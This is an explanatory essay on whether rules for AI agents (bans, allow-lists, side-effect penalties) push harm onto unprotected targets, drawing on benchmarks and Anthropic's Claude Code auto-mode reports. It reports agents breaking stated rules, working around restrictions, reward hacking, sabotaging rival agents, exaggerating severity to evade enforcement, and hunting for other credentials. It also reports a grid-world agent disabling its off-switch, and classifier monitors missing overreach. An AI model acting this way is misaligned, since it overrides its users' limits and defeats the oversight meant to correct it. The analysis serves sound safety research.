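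The 12 open-weight models in this test broke the rule in 32.2% of runs when it appeared in an internal document, but in only 4.7% when the user stated it in the instructions. When the researchers told the agents to keep going until the job was done, and sent them back to work if they stopped early, the rates rose to 43.6% for document rules and 8.5% for user rules. Under this pressure, GLM 5.3 broke 1% of the document rules and gpt-oss-120b broke 90%.

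The agents rarely overlooked the rule. When agents were under pressure to finish, 98% of the document-rule breaches came after the rule had appeared in the agent's tool output. In 87 of 98 breaches that the researchers examined more closely, the agent had written the rule in its reasoning before acting.

This design separates breaches from unfinished work, but it can't detect leakage, because no other payment would satisfy the goal. Testers also need logs, because the six models that broke the most rules each disclosed the breach in at most 9 of the 19 or 20 runs examined.

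Claude has also worked around restrictions instead of stopping. In an October 2026 report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, Anthropic said this happened in most of the cases it found. A workaround is a breach if the people who set the restriction meant it to cover what the model did instead, and leakage if they didn't. Because the report collects cases in which something went wrong, it can't show how often Claude meets a restriction and stops.

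Training can also make a ban less effective. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), four models learned to cheat on coding tasks when cheating earned a reward, even if their instructions prohibited it. The prohibition delayed and reduced the cheating but did not prevent it.

### Damage nobody had forbidden

Agents can also do serious damage without breaking any stated rule. *VERIHARM-BENCH* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on 150 harmless requests that an agent could complete while damaging something else. One program checked whether the agent had finished the task, and another checked for a particular harm. On average, the agents finished 95.1% of the tasks. They finished only 37.0% of all tasks safely and caused the harm while finishing another 58.2%. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest safe completion rate, at 44.7%, and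 Claude Opus 4.8 finished 26.7% safely.

These figures don't estimate how often agents cause harm in ordinary work, because the researchers reworded each task up to five times until a weaker agent finished it and also caused the harm, then kept the 150 best of 1,046 such cases. Human reviewers also judged 4 of a sample of 25 invalid. But each test checks for only one harm in the final state of the computer, so it misses any other damage the agent did.

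One of the tasks comes close to leakage. The original request was to add the contents of one file to another and renumber the lines. The researchers added a requirement that running the script again must not add the same lines twice. The agent met it by emptying the source file, which nobody had asked it to change. The added constraint seems to have led to damage elsewhere, although it was meant to prevent duplicate lines, not to protect anything from harm. Confirming this would require counting how often agents empty the file without the extra requirement. The same comparison across all 150 tasks would show how often added constraints cause harm.

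BACKDROP, the benchmark in which Lia and Dipta plant hazards around otherwise identical tasks, also measured harm outside the task. Across 16 models, the average pass rate fell from 69.5% in the clean version to 31.3% with all four hazards present. Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 96.6% to 56.0%, and GPT-6 Astra from 90.8% to 72.5%. Most of this drop had little to do with agents acting outside their task. The hazard that lowered pass rates most was a request to change the task from someone with no authority to change it. On its own, it eliminated 42.2% of the passes models achieved in the clean version. A message asking for a change in an app the task didn't require eliminated 19.3%.

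More relevantly, agents tried to change such an app in 0.5% of clean runs and 24.5% of runs with the message. No ban varied between the versions, so the increase is due to the message and isn't leakage.

The 0.5% rate shows that agents almost never changed other apps when nobody had steered them towards those apps, so banning such changes would have prevented or displaced little harm. The rate of damage in VeriHarm-Bench is much higher partly because of how the researchers chose the tasks. It may also be higher because files the agent is already working with are easier to harm than an unrelated app. If so, a company looking for unprotected neighbours should start with whatever is closest to the task.

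An agent may also fail to check whether a neighbour matters. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen. They refused a harmful action when the instructions spelled out the harm, but carried out the same action when the evidence of harm was only on screen. When that evidence was in an email they didn't need to open, they almost never opened it and nearly always did the harm. They opened the email in nine runs and stopped in eight of them. A storage agent might similarly delete an untagged thesis because the note explaining its importance is in another folder.

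### Where harm went when a route closed

*Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) came closest to measuring leakage. Two copies of the same model each handled one computer security incident with its own deadline. Each needed a turn in a shared slot to finish, and the slot went to the more severe incident. An agent could delay the other by interfering with the other's incident, which was outside its assignment. It could also exaggerate the severity of its own incident, which its permissions allowed.

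In some runs the assignment was only a written instruction. In others, software enforced it. Either a fixed program refused any action on the other agent's incident, or a second language model reviewed each action. Kanchi ran each combination 40 times. The table shows the number of runs in which the other agent missed its deadline.

| Model | Written assignment only | Fixed program | Reviewing model |
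|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15 | 0 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without enforcement, every missed deadline came with interference in the counterpart's incident. The one miss under enforcement happened because an agent exaggerated its own incident's severity. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the reviewing model, enforcement prevented 15 misses involving interference and was followed by one involving exaggeration, a leakage rate of about 7%. The rate was zero for DeepSeek V3.2 and for Sonnet with the fixed program. A single event is too few for a reliable estimate, but complete displacement would have produced about 15 such misses. The agents did not do less work under enforcement either. With the fixed program, both agents finished in all 40 runs for every model, but without enforcement both finished in only 16 of Sonnet's runs and 21 of DeepSeek's.

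Leakage was probably low because the schedule left enough time for both incidents. An agent that could not interfere could wait its turn, much as a farmer under the soy moratorium could plant on land that was already clear. Leakage might be much higher in a task that only one agent could win. The experiment had no third party to harm, so it could show only whether harm reached the same victim by another route, not whether it moved to a new victim. Every agent had the written assignment, so the experiment measures the effect of enforcing a rule, not of stating one.

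A separate experiment by Kanchi, in which agents competed to release software, suggests that harm depends on which options the agent is shown. No agent sabotaged its competitor when the list of suggested actions left out sabotage, even though the tool for it was always available. When the list included sabotage and stated its payoff, GLM-5 agents chose it in 18 of 52 runs, DeepSeek V3.2 in 48 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in all 52. An agent under a ban may therefore be most likely to harm whichever unprotected things its software presents as alternatives.

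In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) simulated a town of ten agents, all running a Grok model, that could punch, intimidate, steal and commit arson. In some runs, software capped the number of each crime. In one of these, the agents used up their allowance for intimidation and then moved on to punching. This fits the nearest-unblocked-strategy argument, but it is a single run, and the agents might have started punching anyway.

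In the 18 runs where the software refused all four crimes, none took place, because the software made them impossible. The result covers only those crimes, and agents could still mislead one another in messages, which the software did not check. The software also refused 341 attempts at the forbidden crimes, so agents did not always look for an alternative. Hyland-Wood and his co-authors designed parts of the system they tested, though they registered their plans in advance and reported every run.

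More indirect evidence comes from *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which measured how often agents cheated on tasks that require software tools. Closing several routes to cheating reduced the share of runs with cheating from 6.5% to 0.8%, while agents finished about as many tasks as before. The most effective single measure cut cheating by 41.5%. If agents had always switched to another method, the total would not have fallen. The leakage rate for that measure depends on what share of cheating had used the route it closed. If the share was 41.5%, no cheating moved to other routes. If it was 60%, the leakage rate was about 31%.

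| Test | Breaking a rule | Harming a neighbour because of a rule | Doing less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Yes | No | Not separately |
| Lee and colleagues | Yes | No, because no neighbour would serve | Yes |
| VeriHarm-Bench | No ban to break | Finds harm but not whether a rule caused it | Finds unfinished tasks only |
| Lia and Dipta | Finds changes outside the task | Finds harm but not whether a rule caused it | Finds unfinished tasks only |
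| Kanchi | Yes | Yes, by one alternative route | Yes |

The paired test proposed for the storage agent could separate all three outcomes.

### Do agents extend a ban to similar things?

If an agent told to leave tagged files alone also became more careful with untagged ones, the ban would cause blockage. No experiment appears to have tested this with a ban stated in an agent's instructions, and the indirect evidence is mixed.

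Two tasks in the benchmark by Li and colleagues asked the agent to analyse experimental data, check whether the results met statistical thresholds and write a report. Models broke the rules in 66.7% of runs when the report was for a journal, mostly by manipulating the data, and in 4.5% when it was for the renewal of a research grant. With only two tasks, some other difference between them might explain the gap. Still, agents that were honest in one setting were often dishonest in a very similar one, so a ban covering grant reports might do little to prevent dishonesty in journal papers.

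The reasons agents give for holding back are more encouraging. In Kanchi's experiments, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 did not interfere with the other agent in any of 100 runs, even when interfering would have benefited them. They cited harm or fairness in about 88% of their stated reasons, and whose responsibility the work was in only about 28%. An agent that avoids causing harm has the same reason to spare something no rule covers, which may not be true of an agent that merely respects its assignment. But a model's stated reasons may not drive its behaviour, and Opus 5.5 may have realised it was in a test.

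Training can make caution spread, though with a downside. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, trained four small open-weight models on half of a set of 144 simulated tasks and tested them on the other half. In one task, which is almost the same as the storage example, a user with a nearly full disk asks the agent to delete files to free as much space as possible, and the agent should work out for itself that it must keep important files.

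After safety training, the models behaved much more safely on tasks they had not trained on, and later training in helpfulness undid only 16% of the improvement. But the safer models were also less helpful. Across all the training methods, differences in safety scores accounted for 77% of the variation in helpfulness scores. The models did not learn to be both safe and helpful, although they had seen examples of agents that were, such as ones that gathered information and then offered the user clear options.

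Plaut's training covered many kinds of harm, so the results don't show that the effect of banning one category would spread to another. They do suggest that if a ban makes an agent more cautious in general, the agent will avoid some harm only by leaving work unfinished.

### When a blacklist is worth having

The evidence supports using blacklists against a few serious harms, but not relying on them to protect everything an agent might damage. Their main advantage is that people and software can easily tell whether an agent has obeyed. Lee and colleagues scored breaches with ordinary code that checked whether the protected item had changed. Enforcement can also add little overhead. Kanchi's fixed program needed no extra calls to a language model and caused no delay, whereas the reviewing model needed 10 to 30 calls per run.

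A blacklist suits harms that have no close substitute. If a rule forbids an agent to release one unsigned payment, releasing a different payment won't complete the task, so the ban is unlikely to move the harm elsewhere. But the agent is still under pressure to finish, and it must either stop or break the rule. The open-weight models in Unfinished-Bench often broke it, especially when the rule was in a document and the researchers had told them to keep going. For such harms, the company should state the ban directly in the agent's instructions and, where possible, have software enforce it.

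High obedience to a ban is less reassuring when the agent has plenty of substitutes. A storage agent forbidden to touch tagged files has little reason to do so if it has thousands of untagged ones.

Even then, a ban can be worthwhile if it protects something much more valuable than its neighbours, such as the only copy of a hospital's patient records, stored on a disk full of old installers.

A blacklist still misses harms its designers did not foresee, and few companies would think to forbid an agent from emptying a file after copying from it. These harms are also getting harder to foresee as agents gain more ways to act. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, studied about 177,000 publicly available software tools for agents and estimated their use from downloads. Tools that change something, such as by editing a file or sending an email, grew from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65%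 in February 2026. The growth came mainly from general-purpose tools, such as those for controlling a web browser or a whole computer. A company can list most of the damage an agent could do with a tool that only sends payments, but not with one that can do almost anything an employee can do at a desk.

A ban can also allow harmful actions and block helpful ones because it classifies actions by what they are called or what they touch. Kanchi's reviewing model rejected actions that named the other agent's incident and accepted those that named only the agent's own, so it let through the exaggerated severity report that made the other agent miss its deadline. In a small demonstration, it also blocked an action that would have helped the other agent.

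## Does listing only what is allowed stop the leak?

A whitelist keeps an agent away from neighbours that nobody thought of, but the agent still needs a substitute for what it can no longer take, so it takes more of what the list allows. That does little harm if the list is narrow and its contents are expendable. In practice, people often widen the list until it permits almost anything. Nobody appears to have measured how much harm whitelists displace, either for AI agents or for the exotic pets that some countries regulate this way.

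### Forbidden unless listed

A blacklist allows anything its designer forgot to consider, while a whitelist blocks it. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* includes the whitelist approach among its design principles under the name "fail-safe defaults", meaning that a system should deny access unless someone has permitted it.

One argument for whitelists is that people notice what they omit. If an employee can't open a file she needs, she complains and someone fixes the list. An omission from a blacklist can go unnoticed for years, because she has no reason to try opening a file she shouldn't see. An AI agent looking for any way to finish a task is more likely than she is to find the gap.

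Arbital's advice to use whitelists relies on the same default. It would limit an agent to conservative categories, which are sets of strategies and goals that people have actively approved. A drug the agent had just invented would be forbidden, even though nobody had foreseen it.

### Lists in a coding agent

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a current example. By default, it originally asked the user before every file change and command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Anthropic introduced an alternative, auto mode, in March 2026 and began making it the default for most subscribers in August.

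Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three levels of permission. The first is a fixed whitelist of tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, and users can add their own entries. The second lets the agent edit files inside the project folder without a check. Everything else goes to a second AI model, the classifier, which checks the action against the user's request and more than 20 rules about what to block, such as mass deletion or sending internal data outside the company. Because of these rules, the third level works partly like a blacklist.

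Anthropic allows edits inside the project because users can review them with version control, software that records each change to a file. This is a sensible reason to put an action on the allowed list, since displaced harm is less serious where people can undo it. But project folders often contain files that version control doesn't track, such as large data sets, and the agent could permanently damage those.

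### What the storage agent can still destroy

Suppose the company lets the storage agent delete files only from one temporary folder. Without the rule, the agent would have freed its 100 GB by deleting 10 GB of scrap in that folder and 90 GB of files elsewhere on the disk that people wanted. The whitelist protects those 90 GB. If the agent obeys, it can displace harm only to files in the folder.

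| What the folder holds | Deleted from the folder | Leakage rate | Harm-weighted leakage | Space freed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 GB of scrap | 100 GB | 100% | 0% | 100 GB |
| 70 GB of scrap, 30 GB of people's work | 100 GB | 100% | 33% | 100 GB |
| 40 GB of scrap | 40 GB | 33% | 0% | 40 GB |

The table counts a gigabyte of wanted files as one unit of harm and a gigabyte of scrap as none. In the first two rows, the agent moves all its deletions into the folder, just as it moved them onto untagged files under the ban. The whitelist's advantage is that the company chose where the deletions would go. The soy moratorium similarly steered farmers onto land that was already clear.

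In the second row, some employees keep unfinished work in the folder. Without the rule, the agent would have left that work alone, but with the rule it deletes all of it. The entry was too broad because it named a folder rather than the kind of file the company was willing to lose. The third row avoids this harm but leaves 60 GB of the job undone.

Permitted actions can also combine into a forbidden one. If the company lets the agent move files anywhere on the disk and delete files from the temporary folder, the agent can move a thesis into that folder and then delete it. Whoever writes a whitelist therefore has to check what its entries allow in sequence, which gets harder as the list grows.

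Even reading can be put to harmful use. In one incident that Anthropic describes, an agent met a login error and began searching settings files for other credentials it might use. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports another incident, in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but the classifier stopped it. Both agents met an obstacle and turned to a more harmful neighbouring action, but these are selected incidents, so they don't show how often this happens.

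A short whitelist can still permit a lot. Stein found that general-purpose tools are spreading, and a tool of this kind, such as one that controls a computer through mouse clicks, is a single entry on the list but can reach almost every unprotected neighbour on the machine.

### Listing changes instead of tools

A list of allowed tools doesn't separate harmful uses of a tool from harmless ones. In 2018 the AI researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, proposed listing the effects an agent may have. His post, *Worrying about the Vase*, treats the world as a set of objects and lists the ways one kind of object is allowed to turn into another. The agent can learn the list from videos of acceptable changes, and it loses points for any other change.

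For example, a robot might have to carry a box across a room with a vase in its path. The robot tracks each object and estimates the probability of each label it could have. Before it moves, it gives the vase a 95% probability of being "vase" and 5% of being "shards". If it drives straight ahead, those numbers swap, so 90 percentage points move from "vase" to "shards". That change isn't on the whitelist, so the robot receives a penalty proportional to the size of the shift. It receives no penalty for moving the box, because the box's label doesn't change.

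Suppose the robot loses 2 points of reward by taking the longer route round the vase. If the designer sets the penalty for a complete unlisted change at 10 points, the robot would lose 9 points by breaking the vase, so it goes round. If the penalty is 2 points, it would lose only 1.8, so it drives through. Turner's whitelist therefore penalises unlisted changes but does not strictly prohibit them, and an agent will still make one if it gains enough by doing so.

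If the designer had penalised only broken vases, the robot might have knocked over a lamp instead. Under Turner's method, the robot loses points for breaking a lamp even if the designer never thought about lamps. The list also treats breaking and mending as separate changes, so a designer can permit a robot to mend vases without permitting it to break them.

Turner tested the method in 100 small, randomly generated grid-world levels, where he rewarded the agents for reaching a goal quickly. An ordinary learning agent broke more than 80 vases. With moderate noise in its sensors, the agent with the whitelist finished every level and broke none. With the most noise, it failed up to 10 levels. The result is encouraging but limited, because every harm in these levels was a change from one kind of object to another.

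The method doesn't penalise harm that leaves an object the same kind of thing. A robot that avoids the vase by scraping along the wall incurs no penalty if it still recognises the wall as a wall. Turner's own example is passing a powerful magnet over a hard drive, which wipes the data but leaves a hard drive. This fault would make the method useless for the storage agent. If its designers counted each file as an object and penalised deletion, the agent could still empty the files, because an empty file is still a file.

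Turner sketched a finer version that places objects in a mathematical space where similar things lie close together. It compares each change with every approved change, adds the distance between the two starting points to the distance between the two end points, and bases the penalty on the smallest total. A scraped wall may now count as different from a clean one. But changes that resemble approved ones receive only small penalties, so a robot allowed to crumple scrap paper may be penalised very little for crumpling a handwritten letter.

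The method has other gaps. It ignores small shifts in belief that could be sensor noise, so an agent could escape the penalty by doing damage slowly enough. An agent could also start something, look away and later treat the wreckage as a new object. If it comes to think of a floor as a collection of tiles, it may no longer count pulling up the tiles as a change.

Turner considered "clinginess" a deeper problem. The agent loses points when an object changes, whoever changed it, so it has a reason to stop people from breaking their own vases. It might even lock the vases away. This is a new harm caused by the rule, but it isn't leakage, because the rule doesn't displace the agent's activity. In the comments on *Worrying about the Vase*, one researcher called it the most damning fault, since a safeguard shouldn't make a well-behaved agent behave worse. Another suggested penalising only changes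 that would not have happened if the agent had done nothing, an idea that impact penalties develop. Turner doubted that this would be enough, because people also react to what the agent does, and the agent would still lose points for their reactions.

He later added a note saying that the post wrongly assumes that rewards specify an agent's goals. He now thinks they only shape its behaviour during training. If so, even a perfect list of changes wouldn't guarantee that the trained agent cares about it.

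### Approvals that nobody reads

Turner argued that an incomplete whitelist leads to missed opportunities but not to unsafe behaviour. This is true as long as the list stays incomplete. But people want those opportunities, so they ask for exceptions.

Some tasks need a very long whitelist. One commenter on Turner's post gave the example of telling an AI to "make money", which unavoidably affects other people in ways that no short list could cover. Another commenter pointed to research in which the agent asks a human about a few changes outside its whitelist. Turner also suggested that an agent could request an addition to the list when one forbidden change was blocking many useful plans, provided that the agent didn't care about the answer and so had no reason to manipulate the person giving it.

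This works only if the person considers each request. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to carry out an action, though it gave a figure of 93% in its earlier account of auto mode. The high approval rate could mean that most requests are harmless, but the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them, so they do object when there is something substantial to judge.

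Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers had no files of their own at risk, so people may be more careful at work. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these requests with its classifier. Still, the stakes were equally low at the start and end of a session, so they don't explain why refusals fell. Careless testers could have caused part of the decline by clicking faster and so seeing more requests, but fatigue is the more obvious explanation. If users behave at all like these testers, asking for approval will stop only a small share of dangerous exceptions.

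Users also make exceptions permanent. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed anything run through a general programming language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. If these are shares of all active users, as the sum suggests, almost everyone who wrote a rule allowed nearly everything. The share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

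A whitelist that has widened this far gives less protection than a short blacklist, because it doesn't exclude even the obvious harms. Auto mode ignores the broadest whitelist rules while it is on. To do so, it needs a blacklist of rules that are too broad, and Anthropic concedes that "any list will inevitably be incomplete".

The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, far more than the testers did, but caught only 83% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had approved. For example, a request to tidy up some code doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the code's history. A vague instruction can let harmful actions through, just as a broad entry on a list of allowed actions can.

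Users can keep a strict list without constant permission requests by running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that blocks dangerous actions. But Anthropic describes sandboxes as high-maintenance. Someone has to configure each new ability, and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. Users who keep the list strict must therefore either give up some useful work or spend staff time on configuration.

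### Which animals may people keep?

Exotic pet rules are the closest conservation parallel, because governments have tried both kinds of list. Most ban certain species and allow the rest, while a few use a "positive list" of the only species people may keep. The European Commission's *Study on the need for, added value of and feasibility of introducing…* (2026) describes a positive list as reversing the usual presumption, since nobody may keep or sell a species until the authorities have assessed and approved it.

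Eurogroup for Animals, an advocacy group that campaigns for positive lists, argues that when governments restrict single species, trade moves to animals that are less regulated and less studied. *Eksoottisten lemmikkien kauppaa käydään lainsäädännön ulottumattomissa* (2026), an article in the Finnish animal-welfare magazine Eläinten ystävä, reports this argument but gives no figure for how much trade moves.

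Blacklists fall behind. Britton (2026), in *Regulation 1143/2014 has yet to curb the European Union's invasive species crisis*, notes that the EU's list of invasive species covers 114, while more than 13,000 non-native species are already established. Many of those may be harmless, so the gap overstates the problem, but Britton also finds that most listed species are still spreading.

A positive list removes this delay. In *Assessing a reverse approach to traded species protection*, Challender, Hughes and colleagues give the example of cave geckos, which a short burst of intensive collecting could threaten. Under a positive list, a newly discovered gecko would have legal protection before any collector knew about it.

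Belgium adopted the EU's first positive list in 2001, which allowed 42 kinds of mammal. Di Silvestre and van der Hoeven (2016), in *The implementation of the Positive List for mammal pets in Belgium*, call the list a success. They counted 46 cases from 2009 to 2014 in which unlisted mammals had been seized, handed in or found as strays. In late 2015 they found about six advertisements a month for unlisted mammals on Belgian websites. Other researchers had found about 107 a month for exotic mammals in the UK and 211 in Germany, both of which used lists of banned species.

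The comparison is weaker than it looks because Belgium has about a sixth of the UK's population and a seventh of Germany's. Per person, the differences shrink to roughly threefold for the UK and fivefold for Germany. The studies also searched different websites in different years. Eurogroup for Animals, which campaigns for positive lists, published the evaluation. The evaluation has no figures from before 2001, so it cannot show whether the trade fell.

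More importantly, the evaluation didn't check whether buyers switched to birds or reptiles. The Belgian list covered only mammals, so someone who could no longer buy a coati could still have bought a parrot or a lizard. A whitelist with a limited scope can cause leakage outside that scope, just as a ban can.

Differences between national lists leave another gap. *A single list for the single market* (Aguayo and Carpenter, 2025), a report on a possible EU list, argues that these differences seriously undermine all the national lists. A buyer can easily get an animal from a country that allows it, though bringing it home is illegal.

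The wider evidence is also limited. The European Commission's *Reframing the exotic pet trade in Europe* (2026) found little information on which species the EU trades or in what numbers, particularly for reptiles and amphibians. Without these figures, researchers can't tell whether either kind of list shifts trade from one species to another. The Commission's study of positive lists drew on 63 interviews and a survey with 779 responses, according to PET worldwide's *BNA regrets one-sided expert opinion* (2025). In that article, a German keepers' association criticised the presentation of the interim results as one-sided. Eläinten ystävä reports that the finished study found too little evidence to support a list covering all animal groups at once, but concluded that the EU could build one in stages.

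Assessing species takes work and leads to a short list. The Netherlands assessed more than 300 mammals and approved 30, according to Eurogroup for Animals' *The Netherlands introduces new Positive List for mammals* (2022). Some of the rejected species may be good pets that lacked enough evidence in their favour. Similarly, a strict whitelist for an agent blocks harmless actions that nobody has approved yet.

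Challender and colleagues doubt that positive lists would work as a general rule for international wildlife trade. If people still want a forbidden animal, trade may continue illegally, and scarcity can raise the price and attract more poachers. Traders may also rush to collect animals before the law takes effect. A stricter list can lead to more rule-breaking by closing the legal alternatives. Similarly, the storage agent with only 40 GB of scrap in its folder has no permitted way to free the other 60 GB, so it must either stop or break the rule. Open-weight models in Unfinished-Bench often broke rules when faced with that choice.

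## Do penalties on side effects stop the leak?

A penalty on side effects can protect things that nobody thought to list, but only if its measure registers damage to them. In small simulated worlds, agents with such penalties have often avoided harm that their designers never named. Penalties for language-model agents rely more on people or other models to identify which harms count, so they have some of the same gaps as a list. None of the main experiments calculated a leakage rate, so the argument that penalties leak is mostly theoretical.

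An impact penalty is attractive because it does not single out a category. The storage agent would be penalised as much for deleting an untagged thesis as for deleting a tagged one, so in principle there are no unprotected files for it to delete instead. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, in the ideal case, an incomplete objective does no harm if the agent keeps everything the objective omits unchanged.

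Most proposals have the same form:

total reward = task reward − weight × deviation from the baseline

The designer must therefore choose a baseline, a way to measure deviation from it, and a weight for the penalty (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021, *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*). The weight lets an agent make changes that its task needs. An agent told to make an omelette gains enough from breaking eggs to outweigh the penalty, while an agent crossing a room gains too little from a shortcut that breaks a vase. A strict ban on irreversible changes would prevent the agent from breaking the eggs as well as the vase.

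### Three measures of change

The omelette example comes from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018). *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* starts with a simple measure of how hard it would be for the agent to get back to the baseline. In a predictable world, the reachability of a state is γⁿ, where n is the number of steps needed to get there and γ is slightly below 1. If γ is 0.9, a state two steps away has a reachability of 0.81, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. The penalty is 1 minus the reachability of the baseline.

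Once the agent has done something irreversible, this measure ignores any further damage. After the agent breaks one vase, it can never get back to the baseline, so the penalty is already at its maximum and breaking a hundred more adds nothing to it. Krakovna and colleagues showed this fault in a small grid world where a box blocks the way to a goal. The agent can push the box down into a corner, where it will be stuck for good, or take a slightly longer path and push it to the right, where it can still be moved. Neither push lets the agent restore the exact starting position, so both carry the full penalty and the agent takes the shorter path.

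Their alternative, relative reachability, counts how much harder the agent has made it to reach every possible state:

penalty = average over all states of max(0, reachability from the baseline − reachability from the current state)

Once the box is in a corner, the agent can no longer reach any state in which the box is somewhere else. Pushing it there therefore now carries a larger penalty, and in the experiment the agent pushed the box to the right instead.

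Under relative reachability, each further piece of damage still adds less to the penalty. Imagine a world that contains only vases, each either intact or broken for good, and ignore how long it takes to reach a state. Breaking one vase puts half of all the combinations out of reach, and breaking a second raises that to three quarters. After ten vases the penalty is at 99.9% of its maximum, and the eleventh adds less than 0.05 percentage points. An agent whose task requires a lot of irreversible change would have little reason to limit any irreversible change beyond that.

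Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed attainable utility preservation, which measures changes in the agent's ability to pursue other goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, which the agent is not trying to achieve. For each one, the agent estimates how well it could do after a given action and how well it could do after doing nothing:

penalty = sum over auxiliary goals of |attainable value after the action − attainable value after doing nothing|

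The agent's reward falls by this penalty times the weight, divided by the total value attainable after doing nothing. Suppose the agent could score 10, 8 and 2 on three auxiliary goals after doing nothing, but 4, 8 and 3 after shoving a box into a corner. The penalty is 6 + 0 + 1 = 7, and dividing it by the total of 20 gives 0.35. With a weight of 0.67, the default in the experiments, the shove lowers the agent's reward by about 0.23 points.

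The formula penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. In one grid-world experiment, an agent is heading for a goal, but someone will switch it off after two steps unless it disables the off-switch. Disabling the switch makes the agent better able to pursue almost any goal, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it. The agent disabled the switch when only losses were penalized and left it alone under the full formula.

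These experiments used random auxiliary goals, and as few as five were enough. Turner and his co-authors argue that abilities are correlated. For example, spilling paint on a factory floor makes many jobs harder, probably including the one the designers care about.

The third method comes from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. It replaces the penalty with a bonus for keeping future tasks possible. In a predictable world, the bonus is:

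bonus = weight × average over possible future tasks of γ^max(n, m)

Here n is the number of steps the task would take from the current state, and m is the number it would take from the baseline. The agent receives the whole bonus when it finishes its current task and a small fraction of it at each earlier step. With γ at 0.9, a task that takes five steps from the baseline is worth 0.59. If the agent's actions increase that to eight steps, the value falls to 0.43, and if the agent breaks a vase that the task requires, the value is zero. The agent earns nothing extra for making the task faster.

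That cap matters in a grid-world sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the dish, tasks that involve it become impossible. Without the cap, the agent took the dish off the belt in every episode to keep those tasks possible. With the cap, it left the dish alone, because the customer would also have eaten it in the baseline.

The exact method needs too much memory for large worlds. In a puzzle with two boxes and two coins, an ordinary agent left both boxes stuck, and an agent with the exact bonus left neither stuck. An agent with an approximate bonus left an average of 0.53 boxes stuck. With three boxes, only the approximation would run, and it left an average of 1.04 stuck.

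### Choosing the baseline

The choice of baseline can make a penalty cause harm of its own.

| Baseline | State used for comparison | Fault | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | Prevents natural change | Takes the sushi away from the customer |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | Undoes the benefit of the task | Saves a vase, then puts it back in danger |
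| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped its latest action | Leaves delayed damage unrepaired | Leaves a door open, and the wind breaks a vase |

With a starting-state baseline, an agent is penalized even for changes it didn't cause, so it tries to prevent them. Turner's whitelist had the same problem, which he called clinginess.

An inaction baseline solves this, because those changes would also have happened without the agent. But it can penalize the agent for succeeding. In another of the grid worlds, an agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls. Without the agent the vase would have broken, so keeping it intact counts as a deviation. To avoid the penalty, the agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. A storage agent with this baseline might similarly free 100 GB, collect its reward and then restore all the files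 from a backup.

The stepwise baseline penalises each action once, when the agent takes it, so the agent gains nothing by undoing its work. To catch delayed damage, such as a vase that will fall two steps later, the designer can project the effects of both acting and doing nothing into the future. The later paper by Krakovna and colleagues describes a case this misses. An agent has to open the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The agent receives the penalty for the vase when it opens the door. After that, the baseline includes the broken vase, because the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so closing the door does not reduce the penalty.

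They recommend returning to the ordinary inaction baseline and rewarding the agent in every state where the task remains done, so that it won't put the vase back. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward high enough to do this might also outweigh the penalty for new damage, and that it would give the agent a reason to avoid being switched off. They add that many tasks have no clear end, and they call the problem unsolved. Researchers still use the stepwise baseline. For example, *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses it and penalises only changes for the worse.

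Doing nothing can also be dangerous. If an agent driving a car does nothing, the car crashes. A penalty for deviating from that outcome would not penalize the agent for spilling coffee on the seats. Lindner and colleagues conclude that a baseline has to be safe. Krakovna and colleagues answer that it only has to represent what happens by default, since the agent isn't responsible for outcomes it did not cause. That is reasonable for a robot crossing a room, but less so for an agent that people have put in charge of driving.

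### SafeLife

Most of these grid worlds have a few dozen states and one obvious thing to break. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduces a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life. Cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have, so a small disturbance can spread far. An agent earns points for building patterns in marked places or removing red cells. Fragile green patterns lie in its way, and the safety score measures how much the agent disturbs them. Some levels also contain "spawners", which keep producing yellow cells.

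Wainwright and Eckersley tried a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. These are the results for removing red cells in levels with spawners. Each measure is a share of its own maximum.

| Penalty weight | Task performance | Green disturbance | Yellow disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
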